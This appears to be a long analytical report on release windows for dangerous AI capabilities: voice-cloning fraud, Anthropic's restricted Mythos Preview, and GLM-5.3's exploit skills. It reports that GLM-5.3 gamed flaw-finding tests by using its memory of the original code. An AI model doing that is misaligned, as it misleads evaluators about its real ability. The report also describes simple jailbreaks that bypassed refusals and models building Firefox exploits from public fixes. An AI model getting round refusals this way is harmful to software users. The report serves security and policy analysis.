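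OpenAI had built a rival, Voice Engine, in late 2022. OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) explains that the model needs 15 seconds of speech and gradually refines random noise into the speaker's voice. The company showed the technology to policymakers in the summer of 2023, and that September it used Voice Engine for ChatGPT's spoken answers, but only with the voices of actors it had hired. On 29 March 2024, OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) presented the model to the public and explained why the company would not release it widely. OpenAI hoped to start a discussion of how society could adapt. In June it still had not released the model widely.

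By March 2024, ElevenLabs had been open to the public for about 14 months, and Entrepreneur reports that investors had valued it at $1.1 billion that January. Also that January, tens of thousands of Democratic voters received an automated call in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) reports that a magician was paid $150 to make the recording with ElevenLabs. A commentator for GZERO Media objected that nobody needed a limited test of Voice Engine to understand the risks, since criminals were already demonstrating them.

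That objection seems right. OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-2 gained some months because other laboratories also held back, but its delay with Voice Engine only kept one more supplier out of an existing market. An announcement in late 2022 might have given some warning, though probably only weeks or a few months.

Measuring the lag only to open tools would give a much longer and somewhat misleading figure, because criminals could already buy a voice clone from a closed service in 2023. According to Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence zfalšuje hlas bankovního poradce k nerozeznání*, a Czech news article, a student at Brno University of Technology wrote a thesis in June 2024 on faking voices in real time with open-source software. Anton Firc, a researcher there, said in July 2025 that ordinary equipment was in theory enough to make a recording that a layperson could hardly tell from a real voice.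 The lag to open tools was therefore somewhere between one and a half and two and a half years.

### Whether listeners can tell

Older experiments suggested that people could recognize fake voices reasonably well. In one experiment described in *The Voiceprint Fallacy*, 529 English and Mandarin speakers classified recordings correctly 73% of the time. Barrington and colleagues point out that such studies used systems less advanced than the best commercial ones, and often used few speakers and very short clips. They therefore used ElevenLabs to clone the voices of 220 Americans, each from just two recorded answers.

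Researchers first played pairs of clips to 304 listeners and asked whether the same person was speaking in both, without mentioning that some of the voices were artificial.

| Pair of clips | How often the median listener answered "same person" |
|---|---|
| Two real recordings of one person | 100% |
| A real recording and that person's clone | 83% |
| Real recordings of two people with similar voices | 11% |

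Another 300 listeners heard clips one at a time and judged whether each voice was real or cloned. Half the clips were clones. Listeners correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices, compared with 50% for guessing. Someone who judged phone calls with the same accuracy would believe about four in ten cloned callers and mistake about a third of genuine callers for clones.

Listeners were even less able to tell AI voices from real ones in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used ElevenLabs to clone 40 speakers from about four minutes of speech each. Fifty British listeners judged 58% of the clones and 62% of the real recordings to be human, which is not a significant difference. When the researchers repeated the test with 50 new listeners and a wider mix of voices, the figures were 70% and 72%.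 Listeners judged only about 40% of generic AI voices, which imitate no particular person, to be human.

In these experiments, a group that heard real recordings mixed with generic AI voices judged 81% of the real ones to be human, compared with 62% in a group that heard the same recordings mixed with clones. Convincing fakes apparently make people doubt real speakers too, which is a problem if a daughter who calls about an accident really has had one.

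Lavan and colleagues removed breaths and hesitations from all their recordings, including the real ones, which took away some clues. Barrington's listeners did better with longer and unscripted clips. But natural hesitations may no longer help much. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), people heard 16 excerpts from simulated scam calls, and their average accuracy was below chance. They took pauses, changes of tone and emotion as signs of a human speaker, and current systems increasingly reproduce all of these.

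The listeners in Barrington's and Lavan's experiments judged strangers' voices. A mother knows her daughter's voice far better, but she would be hearing it over the phone, in distress, and without expecting to have to judge whether it was real. Error rates on real calls could therefore be higher or lower than in the experiments.

According to TechRadar's *‘It 100% sounded just like her’*, Fred Heiding and colleagues surveyed 4,100 American adults about AI-powered calls from a supposed relative in trouble. Up to 36.1% said they would comply or were unsure, and how persuasive the call was mattered more than how human it sounded. The survey measured only what people said they would do, but it suggests that getting better at recognizing cloned voices would prevent fewer losses than the listening tests imply.

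### How much money cloned voices take

Official figures attribute surprisingly small losses to this kind of call. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which summarises complaints to the bureau's internet crime centre, is the first to give AI its own category. The figure for imposter scams below comes from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and the others from the FBI.

| What Americans reported losing in 2025 | Amount |
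|---|---|
| All internet crime | $20.9 billion |
| Imposter scams of every kind | $3.5 billion |
| Crimes in which the complaint mentions AI | $893 million |
| Of these, investment scams | $632 million |
| Of these, fraudulent payment requests to businesses | $30 million |
| "Distress" scams, in which a caller poses as a relative in trouble | over $5 million |

The last row, distress scams, is the closest to cloned-voice fraud and accounts for about 0.6% of the AI-related losses. The FBI describes these scams as using voice cloning, but it's unclear whether the $5 million covers only calls with a cloned voice. Investment scams account for 71%. In those, criminals mostly use AI to hold thousands of chat conversations at once, though some also fake a celebrity's voice in an advertisement.

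The $3.5 billion lost to imposter scams includes losses to texts, emails and callers who used their own voices. The FTC doesn't say how much of it involved cloning, so the total shows how much impersonation costs but can't be used to measure the damage from cloned voices.

The true amount for cloned voices is probably well above $5 million. Many victims never report, and the FBI applied its AI label only when a victim mentioned AI, according to PPC Land's *AI linked fraud costs Americans 893 million FBI reports for 2025*. Some losses from cloned voices are also counted in other categories, such as when a scammer calls the accounts department in the chief executive's voice. Losses to companies can be large. In 2024 the engineering firm Arup lost about $25 million after an employee joined a video meeting with deepfakes of his colleagues, according to Samoa News' *AI is supercharging money scams*.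 That is five times what Americans reported losing to distress scams in a year.

Errors in the other direction are also possible, because victims rarely learn whether the voice they heard was cloned. *AI ‘voice cloning’ scams are on the rise* (Duffy, 2026) describes Deborah Del Mastro, a Californian who paid thousands of dollars after a call that sounded like her daughter. She only suspects a clone, and the caller could have been a stranger crying convincingly. Centrum.cz notes that Czech police usually don't say in their published cases whether the caller had cloned a voice. The FBI has only one year of figures, so they can't show how fast the problem is growing.

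### What became of OpenAI's requests

When OpenAI presented Voice Engine, it asked banks to phase out voice as proof of identity, governments to explore ways to protect people's voices, the public to learn what AI can do, and the industry to speed up work on tracing where audio comes from.

Voice authentication had the clearest deadline, because it fails once a cloned voice is close enough to the customer's. The software converts a recording into a list of numbers that describe the voice and compares it with a list stored earlier for that customer. Barrington's team used a program of this kind, with 192 numbers per voice, to find speakers who sounded alike. Cloning systems are built to reproduce the same characteristics, so a better clone should produce numbers closer to the customer's.

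Some banks still use voice authentication. Tim Joslyn, technology chief of the payments company Paymentology, says that it has already failed and that banks relying on it are exposed (PYMNTS, *The Next Fraud Frontier Is the Impostor Who Passes Every Check*, 2026). Paymentology sponsored the research and has an interest in selling alternatives, and Joslyn doesn't say how many banks still rely on voice authentication.

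The Russian bank T-Bank tells its customers that nobody can fake their biometric data. Mail.ru's *Мошенники запугивают кражей биометрии и предлагают перевод на свой счёт* reports that the bank was responding to a scam in which callers claim that criminals have cloned the victim's voice and are emptying his account, so he must move his savings to a "protected" one. The bank was right in practice, since a recording alone would not get through its several layers of checks. The bank also credits biometric checks with stopping thefts of 272 million roubles in the past year, which helps to explain why a bank might keep them. A check that a clone can beat still stops thieves who don't make one, and it does little harm when used alongside other checks, though accepting a voice alone is dangerous.

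Institutions took up the request for public education most readily. Mint's *Cyber fraud alert* reports that the State Bank of India warned its customers about cloned voices on 16 October 2026. Banks in Britain and Australia have done the same. KOAA's *Banking scams evolve with AI* reports that American banks are running a campaign on what a bank will never ask for. In June, the FTC and other agencies ran a twelve-day campaign about people posing as officials or companies.

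The advice has improved. Strange pauses used to be listed as a warning sign, but Duffy notes that they may no longer occur. Training people to hear the difference has shown little promise. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes an experiment in which hearing examples of fakes beforehand improved performance only slightly, and *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* found that brief training changed listeners' brain responses but not their judgements. Most campaigns now tell people to hang up and call back on a known number, or to agree on a family code word, because neither requires them to recognise a fake voice.

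A personal question can serve the same purpose. In 2024 a Ferrari executive became suspicious of a caller claiming to be his chief executive, and asked which book the real one had recently recommended to him. The caller could not answer. Del Mastro called her daughter only after sending the money, and her daughter answered at once from work. The method is nearly free and probably works when people use it, but they have to remember it in a panic.

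Legal protection came quickly where an existing law already applied. In February 2024, weeks after the New Hampshire calls, the Federal Communications Commission made AI-generated voices in robocalls illegal, as Slator's *OpenAI Cautiously Debuts Multilingual Generative Voice Engine* notes. The commission only had to rule that a cloned voice counts as "artificial" under a 1991 law, which already banned most such calls without the recipient's consent. The political consultant behind the Biden calls was fined $6 million and faced two dozen criminal charges. The telephone company that carried them was fined $1 million, which gives other carriers a reason to check their traffic.

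The ruling does much less about criminals who phone one family at a time, because their scams were already illegal. The FTC's 2024 rule gives it stronger powers against people who impersonate businesses and government agencies, but not against those who impersonate relatives. The agency has obtained over $70 million for victims under that rule, equal to about 2% of what people reported losing to imposters in 2025 alone. Other legal changes mainly help performers and people whose voices have commercial value. Tennessee passed a law to protect musicians in 2024, and a Berlin court ruled in August 2025 that unauthorised cloning violates personality rights. An actor can sue an advertiser under such a ruling, but the victim of a scam call would first have to identify the caller.

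Tracing has made the least progress during live calls, where it would help most. OpenAI put a watermark, a hidden signal that identifies the source, into all audio from Voice Engine, but criminals can use a tool that adds none, as they can with provenance marks on pictures. Other software tries to recognise fakes without a watermark, but a master's thesis accepted in Brno in June 2026 concluded that no detector yet works reliably across different voice generators and collections of recordings, Centrum.cz reports. Detectors also mostly analyse a recording after the call, when the money may be gone. Checking calls as they happen would require software to listen to private conversations, a concern that Barrington and colleagues raise.

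### The check that cloning services could make

OpenAI also proposed two safeguards for companies that sell cloned voices. A service should verify that the original speaker is knowingly taking part, for example by having them read a newly generated sentence aloud. It should also refuse to copy voices that closely resemble prominent people's. A block on the sitting president's voice would have been an obvious obstacle for the magician in the New Hampshire case.

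Lavan's experiment shows that ElevenLabs, the leading service, did not require speakers to take part in 2024. The researchers made their 40 clones from an existing database of speech recordings, which they could hardly have done if the company had required each speaker to read a new sentence. This is evidence about only one product, and the company may have tightened its rules since. But in May 2026 Duffy still described AI tools that let anyone copy a voice from a few seconds of audio.

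This check was probably the cheapest effective measure. A service needs only a short live recording and long-available software to compare it with the sample. Companies that left it out probably did so for commercial reasons. The check slows down every paying customer, including those with a good reason to use old recordings. OpenAI's partners, for instance, restored a young patient's voice from a video she had made for a school project. The check mostly protects people who aren't customers, and a company that introduces it alone may lose business to one that doesn't.

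The same imbalance may explain why warnings spread faster than other measures. A bank can publish a warning at almost no cost, and customers must then remember it. Dropping voice authentication lengthens calls and annoys customers who like it, while people who are tricked by a cloned voice into sending money often bear the loss themselves. The robocall ruling is an exception, but in that case the victim was a president, a primary election was at stake, and regulators only had to reinterpret an existing law.

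A consent check would have been most useful in 2023, when criminals without technical skills had few other ways to clone a voice. It would still stop some of them today, and anyone who got past it would leave payment records for the police. But a determined fraudster can now avoid the check entirely by running open-source software on his own computer.

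## Claude Mythos Preview: giving defenders access first

When OpenAI held back GPT-2 and Voice Engine, it mainly gave other people time to think about the consequences. In April 2026 Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview from general release but gave it to organisations that could use it to repair their software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, claimed that AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. Within a few weeks Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One of them, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it.

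*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as general-purpose. Anthropic attributes the model's hacking ability to its general skill at programming and reasoning. Other developers were working on the same skills, so Anthropic expected them to catch up soon.

Anthropic said it withheld the model because no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent its misuse. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that tested the model, found its refusals inconsistent. According to R&D World, the model refused to write an attack against a live system, then complied with the same request after an unrelated change to its setup. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic withheld the model because it lacked the computing capacity to serve the public, which could be true alongside the safety reason. The Decoder's *The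 myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* repeats that report.

### Who got the model

Project Glasswing began with eleven outside partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

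The case for starting with so few organisations is that their software runs nearly everywhere. If Microsoft or the Linux developers repair a flaw, a hospital outside Glasswing is safer once it installs the update. But these updates won't fix flaws in old equipment from suppliers outside the programme, or mistakes in how the hospital's own network is set up.

The first group included few organisations from power, water, healthcare or communications. On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, partly to fill those gaps (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). That brought the total to about 200, but Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. In October it reorganised access into three tiers that security professionals can apply for.

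OpenAI's similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, gives vetted defenders more capable hacking models, such as GPT-5.5-Cyber, under closer monitoring. By the summer it was part of a larger programme, Daybreak, which also controlled access to the strongest defensive features of GPT-5.6. That model had already beaten Mythos Preview on one test of exploit-writing, according to SC Media. Defenders' head start therefore depended on both companies restricting access.

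Palo Alto Networks extended access through its own alliance, but R&D World points out that the listed members were all consulting and IT firms, such as Accenture, Deloitte and IBM. A university laboratory or a small manufacturer would have to hire one of them or wait. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance, an American non-profit, expects the gap to keep widening, because organisations that already use AI for defence will be better prepared for the next generation of attacks.

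In early June Anthropic launched its next models, Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 was a public model of the same class with strict limits on hacking. On 12 June the American government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company could comply only by disabling both models for every customer. The government lifted the order at the end of June, after Anthropic had added safeguards. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* reports that access would return from 1 July.

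The order did not cover Mythos Preview, so Glasswing's partners could presumably keep using it. But the order showed that a defender who relies on one company's closed model can lose access to it within hours, for reasons unrelated to the defender's actions. The federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, did not begin scanning government systems with Mythos until after the order was lifted, nearly three months after the launch.

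### Recognising a flaw and exploiting it

The best independent evidence that the model could do something new comes from AISI's simulated networks. A later version of Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones", the corporate network, and was the first model to complete "Cooling Tower", a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial control system. According to Epoch AI, it succeeded at "Cooling Tower" in three of ten attempts, while every other model had failed every attempt. Neither network had active defenders.

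Other researchers soon questioned how special the model was. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* tested small or cheap models on flaws that Anthropic had used as examples. Its author, Fort, founded AISLE, which sells its own AI system for finding flaws. One of the flaws was in the FreeBSD operating system, where a function copied data from the network into a space with 96 free bytes without checking that it would fit, so an attacker could write up to 304 bytes too many. Fort showed eight models the faulty function and explained where its data came from. All eight found the flaw, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens. A flaw in OpenBSD, another operating system, was harder. One small open-weight model identified it completely, while another labelled the code sound.

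These models had much less to do than Mythos Preview, which had to find the right function among thousands of files. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this objection and adds that the models received hints about what kind of flaw to look for. In a second test, prompted by a reader's challenge, Fort gave six models both the faulty FreeBSD function and the repaired one, three times each. Every model flagged the faulty version every time, but three of them also flagged the repaired version every time, and only one was right in all six runs. A model that flags both versions hasn't distinguished them, so its flagging of the faulty one is little evidence that it found the flaw.

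Fort concludes that the advantage lies in the system around the model, which chooses where to look and filters out false alarms. AISLE's follow-up, *System Over Model*, reports that the company's scanner found the FreeBSD flaw with equally small models and without preselected code. This answers the objection about preselected code better than the one about false alarms, because someone still has to sort the alarms.

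*We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, by Vidoc Security, another company that sells such tools, used the publicly available GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers chose files that contained known flaws, and the model divided each file into sections and searched them. Both models found the FreeBSD flaw and one in Botan, a cryptography library, in all three attempts. Only Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw, and neither fully identified the flaws in FFmpeg and wolfSSL, two other widely used programs. Scanning a file cost less than $30, so scanning a project with 5,000 files would cost up to $150,000, which is affordable for a bank but not for a group of volunteers.

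Daniel Stenberg, the lead maintainer of curl, a data transfer tool built into a huge number of products, was also unimpressed. Mythos Preview examined curl's 178,000 lines of code and reported five problems, of which one was a real but minor vulnerability. Stenberg called the launch "an amazingly successful marketing stunt". His experience is good evidence that earlier tools could find most of what Mythos Preview could find in curl, but curl is unusual because it is among the most heavily checked programs in the world and several AI scanners had already examined it.

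Security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, flatly denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. Epoch AI, more cautiously, thinks that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws and that Mythos Preview's advantage was mostly in raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better. Serious vulnerabilities published by 21 notable organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but Anthropic's free credits may have caused much of the rise by paying for more searching.

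Exploiting a flaw is a different task from finding one. In the FreeBSD case, the complete attack needed more than 1,000 bytes, but the flaw gave the attacker only about 304. Mythos Preview split the attack across 15 network requests. None of Fort's models proposed this, even when he described the problem to them. Some suggested other approaches that looked plausible, but he didn't test them. Vidoc did not attempt an exploit.

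The gap between models is much larger on tests that supply a known flaw and require only the exploit. *Claude Mythos Preview*, a post on Hugging Face's forum, reports that Anthropic counted 181 working Firefox exploits by Mythos Preview, compared with two by Opus 4.6 in several hundred attempts. Epoch combined about fifteen cyber tests, most of them about building exploits, and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. People who had thought GPT-5.5 was just as good were often looking at results from an early version of Mythos Preview, or at tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

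*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas et al., 2026) explains that Mythos Preview's ability to develop exploits was one of Anthropic's main reasons for restricting the model. The critics and Anthropic are therefore partly arguing about different things. The critics show convincingly that other models could also find flaws, but their tests barely address the claim about exploits.

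### When the window opened and how long it was supposed to last

If the dangerous capability is recognising a flaw in a given piece of code, there was no window in April 2026, because anyone could already download models that did it. AISLE had been finding flaws with AI since mid-2025, and other defenders could have done the same. If the capability is building complete exploits, the window lasted 143 days, from the public warning on 7 April to 28 August, when Z.ai put the weights of GLM-5.3 online, although GLM-5.3 was still weaker at this task. Glasswing's first partners had a few weeks more, because many of them were already using Mythos Preview when Anthropic announced it.

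The later date is the better one to use for unskilled attackers, because they also need help building the exploit. It also matters for flaws that developers have already fixed. A published fix shows attackers the flaw, so most of their remaining work is building the exploit. A model that builds exploits quickly leaves users less time to install the fix.

Lee Klarich, technology chief of Palo Alto Networks, estimated in May that organisations had three to five months before AI-driven exploits became "the new norm". On 2 June, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027.

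The forecasts concern different events, so one can be right and the other wrong. Palo Alto Networks sells protection against such attacks and had an interest in making them seem urgent, but GLM-5.3's release fell within its range of August to October. Counting AISI's measured lag of four to seven months from April gives a similar range. Anthropic's forecast has not strictly failed, because GLM-5.3 is one model from one company and had still not caught up with Mythos Preview. But the forecast was too optimistic for planning defences, because attackers need only one capable model that they can download, and they got one less than three months later. A water company that planned on having at least six months would have been halfway through its preparations.

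### From a flaw found to a fix installed

Finding a software flaw doesn't protect users until someone has confirmed it, reported it and written a fix, and the users have installed the fix. Anthropic reported on 22 May, in *Project Glasswing* (2026), that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. This headline figure counts all the flaws found, whether or not they had been confirmed or fixed. Anthropic gave few details because descriptions of unfixed flaws would help attackers, and it didn't give a total for how many the partners had fixed.

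The examples suggest that companies with their own engineers can move quickly. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Opus 4.6. In three weeks, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to fix over 2,100 flaws, mostly in their own code.

Progress has been much slower for open-source software. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself and publishes a count for each stage. Some of the May figures below come from the progress report. The May figures for reports and fixes come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a mailing-list post that quotes the dashboard. The November figures come from Anthropic (2026) and also include flaws found by its other models.

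| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 (only those the model rated serious) | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 (only those the model rated serious) | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Fix installed by users | no figure | no figure |

The first row counts unchecked suspicions, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as every distinct crash or hypothesis the model produced. People confirmed 94% of those they checked, but they prioritized the ones that looked most serious, so the share may be lower among the rest. "Confirmed" also includes flaws that someone had already reported or that maintainers don't intend to fix. The rows aren't strictly successive stages, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without an outside check,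 in some cases at the maintainers' request.

In late summer, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared the dashboard with Anthropic's published list of individual findings and found some of the numbers hard to reconcile. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities. The dashboard counted 421 fixes, but the list showed only 202. Anthropic withholds the details of a flaw until an agreed period has passed, which might explain part of the difference, but its separate lists of public identifiers also disagreed with each other. Garrity also found that the model overrated severity. Where both ratings were available, the model rated 91.5% of flaws high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

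Anthropic says human checking is the bottleneck, and it has confirmed many flaws that it lacks the capacity to report yet. But its figures suggest that fixing is slower. Between May and November, maintainers received about 150 reports a week and fixed about 23 flaws a week. By November, 4,458 reported flaws had no recorded fix. At 23 a week, maintainers would need almost four years to clear them, even with no new reports. This estimate is rough because some reports are wrong or trivial, Anthropic misses some fixes, and the pace may improve. Still, faster checking alone would mostly add to the maintainers' backlog.

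Anthropic reported in May, when the programme was less than seven weeks old, that serious flaws took an average of two weeks to fix. That average can include only flaws that maintainers had already fixed, so it leaves out the slowest cases, which were still open.

Open-source maintainers are often volunteers, and AI had already been taking up their time. Stenberg closed curl's reward scheme for reported flaws after receiving many worthless AI-written reports. Stenberg (2026), in *curl up 2026 summary*, describes the situation since about March as "high quality chaos". Good reports take more work than bad ones because a maintainer can't throw them away. In another post, Stenberg says that 41 of 45 findings from an AI bug-finding effort were real problems and that eleven were still open. Most were so minor that he wondered whether curl should keep taking part. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic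 to send reports more slowly.

The original budget did little to get flaws fixed. Anthropic offered up to $100 million to cover use of the model and gave $4 million to the organisations that support open-source maintainers, although partners can also use the model to write fixes. In June it said it would steadily shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them and getting the fixes installed.

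More automation would help, up to a point. A working exploit proves that a flaw is real, so Mythos Preview's ability to write exploits saves defenders time, even though it also makes the model dangerous. Cloudflare runs about fifty AI searchers at once and has a separate model try to disprove their findings. But its security chief, Grant Bourzikas, warns against releasing fixes faster than engineers can test them, because a bad fix may do more harm than the flaw. He recommends dividing networks so that an intruder who exploits one flaw can't reach everything else.

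The industry's usual timetable for publishing flaws was also long compared with the window. People who find a flaw usually give the developer 90 days before publishing it, or publish about 45 days after a fix if that comes sooner. For a flaw that Anthropic discovered on 22 May, the 90 days ended on 20 August, eight days before GLM-5.3 became available for download. The dashboard recorded only 421 open-source fixes at about that time, and Anthropic notes that a released fix may not be widely installed.

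## GLM-5.3 and the software flaws of October 2026

Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and released the weights two weeks later, 143 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai set aside those two weeks to test the model and strengthen its safeguards, and gave only selected security partners access in controlled environments.

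Z.ai had released the previous version, GLM-5.2, on 16 June, only 59 days before the announcement. The company made GLM-5.3 by training GLM-5.2 further rather than starting from scratch. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that this training used a larger and more varied set of practice tasks, some of which rewarded the model for finding security flaws. The model's ability to exploit flaws then grew more than Z.ai had intended.

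This jump would have been hard to predict from tests of open models. In July CAISI and its British counterpart tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working exploit. Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, on any of the 41 tasks. Defenders reassured by that result had at most eight weeks before people could download a much stronger model.

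### How GLM-5.3 compares with closed models

| Tester | What it tested | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Finding known flaws (CyberGym) | 84.5% | Mythos 5: 83.8% |
| Z.ai | Progress towards an exploit (ExploitBench) | 54.4% | Mythos 5: 78.0% |
| Anthropic | Complete exploits (ExploitBench) | 50 of 410 attempts | Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 |
| Irregular | Long attacks on simulated networks | 3 of 13 scenarios | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10 in a similar test |
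| CAISI | Several cyber tests combined | about 4 months behind | US frontier |
| Epoch AI | Several cyber tests combined | 6 to 7 months behind | closed frontier |

Z.ai's scores come from CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*, which notes that nobody had independently verified them. Z.ai's model card lists the Anthropic model as Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, so it is unclear which version Z.ai compared its model with. The Anthropic and CAISI figures come from Kumari's (2026) *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, and the comparison with GPT-6 Astra comes from The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

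Anthropic's result looks much better for GLM-5.3 than Z.ai's, although both used ExploitBench. Z.ai gave credit for each stage a model reached, while Anthropic counted only complete exploits. Anthropic also compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, from April, while Z.ai compared it with a model from June. The two results are therefore compatible, since GLM-5.3 had roughly caught up with Mythos Preview on this test but not with the June model. The difference between 50 and 56 exploits is small enough to be chance.

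Anthropic is a competitor that keeps its own models closed, so it has an interest in showing that open models are dangerous. But it gains little commercially from reporting that a free model nearly equals one it had restricted, and it said its findings broadly matched those of CAISI, a government body. The Japanese government's AI Safety Institute also found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as GLM-5.2 at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The finding agrees with Z.ai's own claim.

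CAISI put the lag at four months and Epoch put it at six to seven, probably because they combine different tests. CAISI's figure is at the lower end of the four to seven months that AISI measured in July. The lag may be greater on long attacks. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, had first seen comparable progress in GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, which would put GLM-5.3 up to eight months behind. GLM-5.3's result was still the best Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model.

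The scores for finding flaws are less reliable than those for exploiting them. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, describes how Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked the model to identify them. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had used its memory of the original code. A model that remembers the correct version can spot a change without understanding why it is dangerous. Irregular saw the same behaviour in closed models, so it doesn't necessarily give GLM-5.3 an advantage over them, but it makes results on familiar code weaker evidence that a model can find new flaws.

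The safeguards that Z.ai had strengthened during the two weeks made little difference. GLM-5.3 refused Anthropic's plainly malicious requests, but Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past its refusals in 64% to 100% of their tests. These techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. The 100% came from a copy of the model that Anthropic had altered to stop it refusing. Several developers published similar copies within days of the release. Irregular used the official version, which refused none of the 13 attacks.

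### Turning published fixes into attacks

Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3 could exploit the patch gap in Firefox, a browser with about 200 million users (Ament, Edelman and Barry 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*). The gap exists because Firefox is open source, so anyone can read a security fix before Mozilla ships it. For each Firefox version, the researchers gave the model only information that was public when that version came out, and up to 48 hours to build an attack.

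GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October. For each, it produced a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer and send them to the attacker without the visitor clicking anything. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. The model did not refuse, and none of the companies hosting it intervened, although the researchers had described the work as a security exercise.

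This is strong evidence that an open-weight model can do a job that used to require an expert or special access to a frontier model, but weaker evidence about what a novice can do. Epoch set out to imitate an unsophisticated hacker, but it spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in total, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment. The six successful attacks account for only about 6% of that. A criminal starting from nothing would need to do some of the same preparation, but only once, and could share the result.

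The researchers attacked their own machines. A real attacker would also have to lure people to the page and then profit from the stolen files. The experiment doesn't show that anyone has done this with GLM-5.3, and Epoch makes no claim about whether open models help attackers or defenders more overall.

Similar attempts on Google's Chrome failed after about another $100,000 of computing. Yet GLM-5.3 did well on ExploitBench, which uses flaws in one component of Chrome, so breaking that component is evidently much easier than getting through all the protections around it. Epoch warns that attempts with better instructions or a stronger open model might still succeed, and it expected the weights of one candidate, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in early November.

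The attacks on the most recent Firefox versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw. Epoch reported it, and Mozilla fixed it in the version of 27 October, which should make similar attacks harder. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, and shipping them faster. Firefox and Chrome already update every week. But if a fix becomes public just after a weekly release and an attacker needs two days to build an attack from it, the attacker still has five days to use it before the next release.

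Mozilla's repairs with Mythos Preview in the spring did not stop GLM-5.3 in the autumn, and each new fix can help attackers until users install it. Using a head start to find flaws therefore helps only if the fixes reach users before attackers can read them with a capable model.

### October 2026 by date

The most serious test came in October, which some security specialists called "Black October". The largest incident concerned PHP, a programming language that runs on about 70% of the websites whose server language can be identified. Researchers had known about this type of flaw for about two decades but thought it was too difficult to exploit. According to Mother Jones, researchers found a way to exploit it in August using new closed models from OpenAI and Google.

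| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August | Researchers work out how to exploit the PHP flaws |
| 17 October | Amazon records an attempted attack, before the flaws are public |
| 20 October | PHP's maintainers announce an emergency update |
| 21 October | They release the fix; the US National Security Agency urges site owners to install it or go offline |
| 26 October | The security firm Dream Research reports 24 compromised firewalls |
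| 28 October | The Dutch cybersecurity centre is still investigating 354 products |

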